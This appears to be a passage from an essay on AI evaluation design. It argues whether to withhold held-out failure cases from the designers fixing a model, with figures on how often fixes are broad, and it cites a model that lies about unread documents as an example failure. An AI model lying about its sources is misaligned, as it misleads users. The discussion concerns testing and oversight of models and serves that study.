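Sealing the cases makes a released model more trustworthy, because 64% of releases are broad fixes, compared with 44% when the designers see everything. Showing everything would match that 64% only if it raised the prior to 0.60. But sealing produces fewer than half as many good models, and most attempts end with nothing to release. Sealing makes sense if a narrow fix could do serious harm and the developer can wait. If the developer must release some model by a deadline, whatever the tests find, it should show the designers everything. The reply also points out that a company may be unwilling to throw away many training runs that cost billions of dollars each.

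The developer can avoid most of this conflict by withholding individual cases instead of whole kinds of failure. It could tell the designers that the model also lies about unread documents, show them half of the examples, and test on the other half. The test would be less demanding because the designers could aim at that kind of failure, but they would at least know about it. If a failure is already hurting users, the designers should see everything about it at once, and outsiders can write new cases for the final test.

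The cases also don't have to stay sealed. After the final test, the developer can give them to the designers and let them improve M again. The earlier result would then apply only to the old version, so the new version would need to be tested on another set of unseen cases before release.
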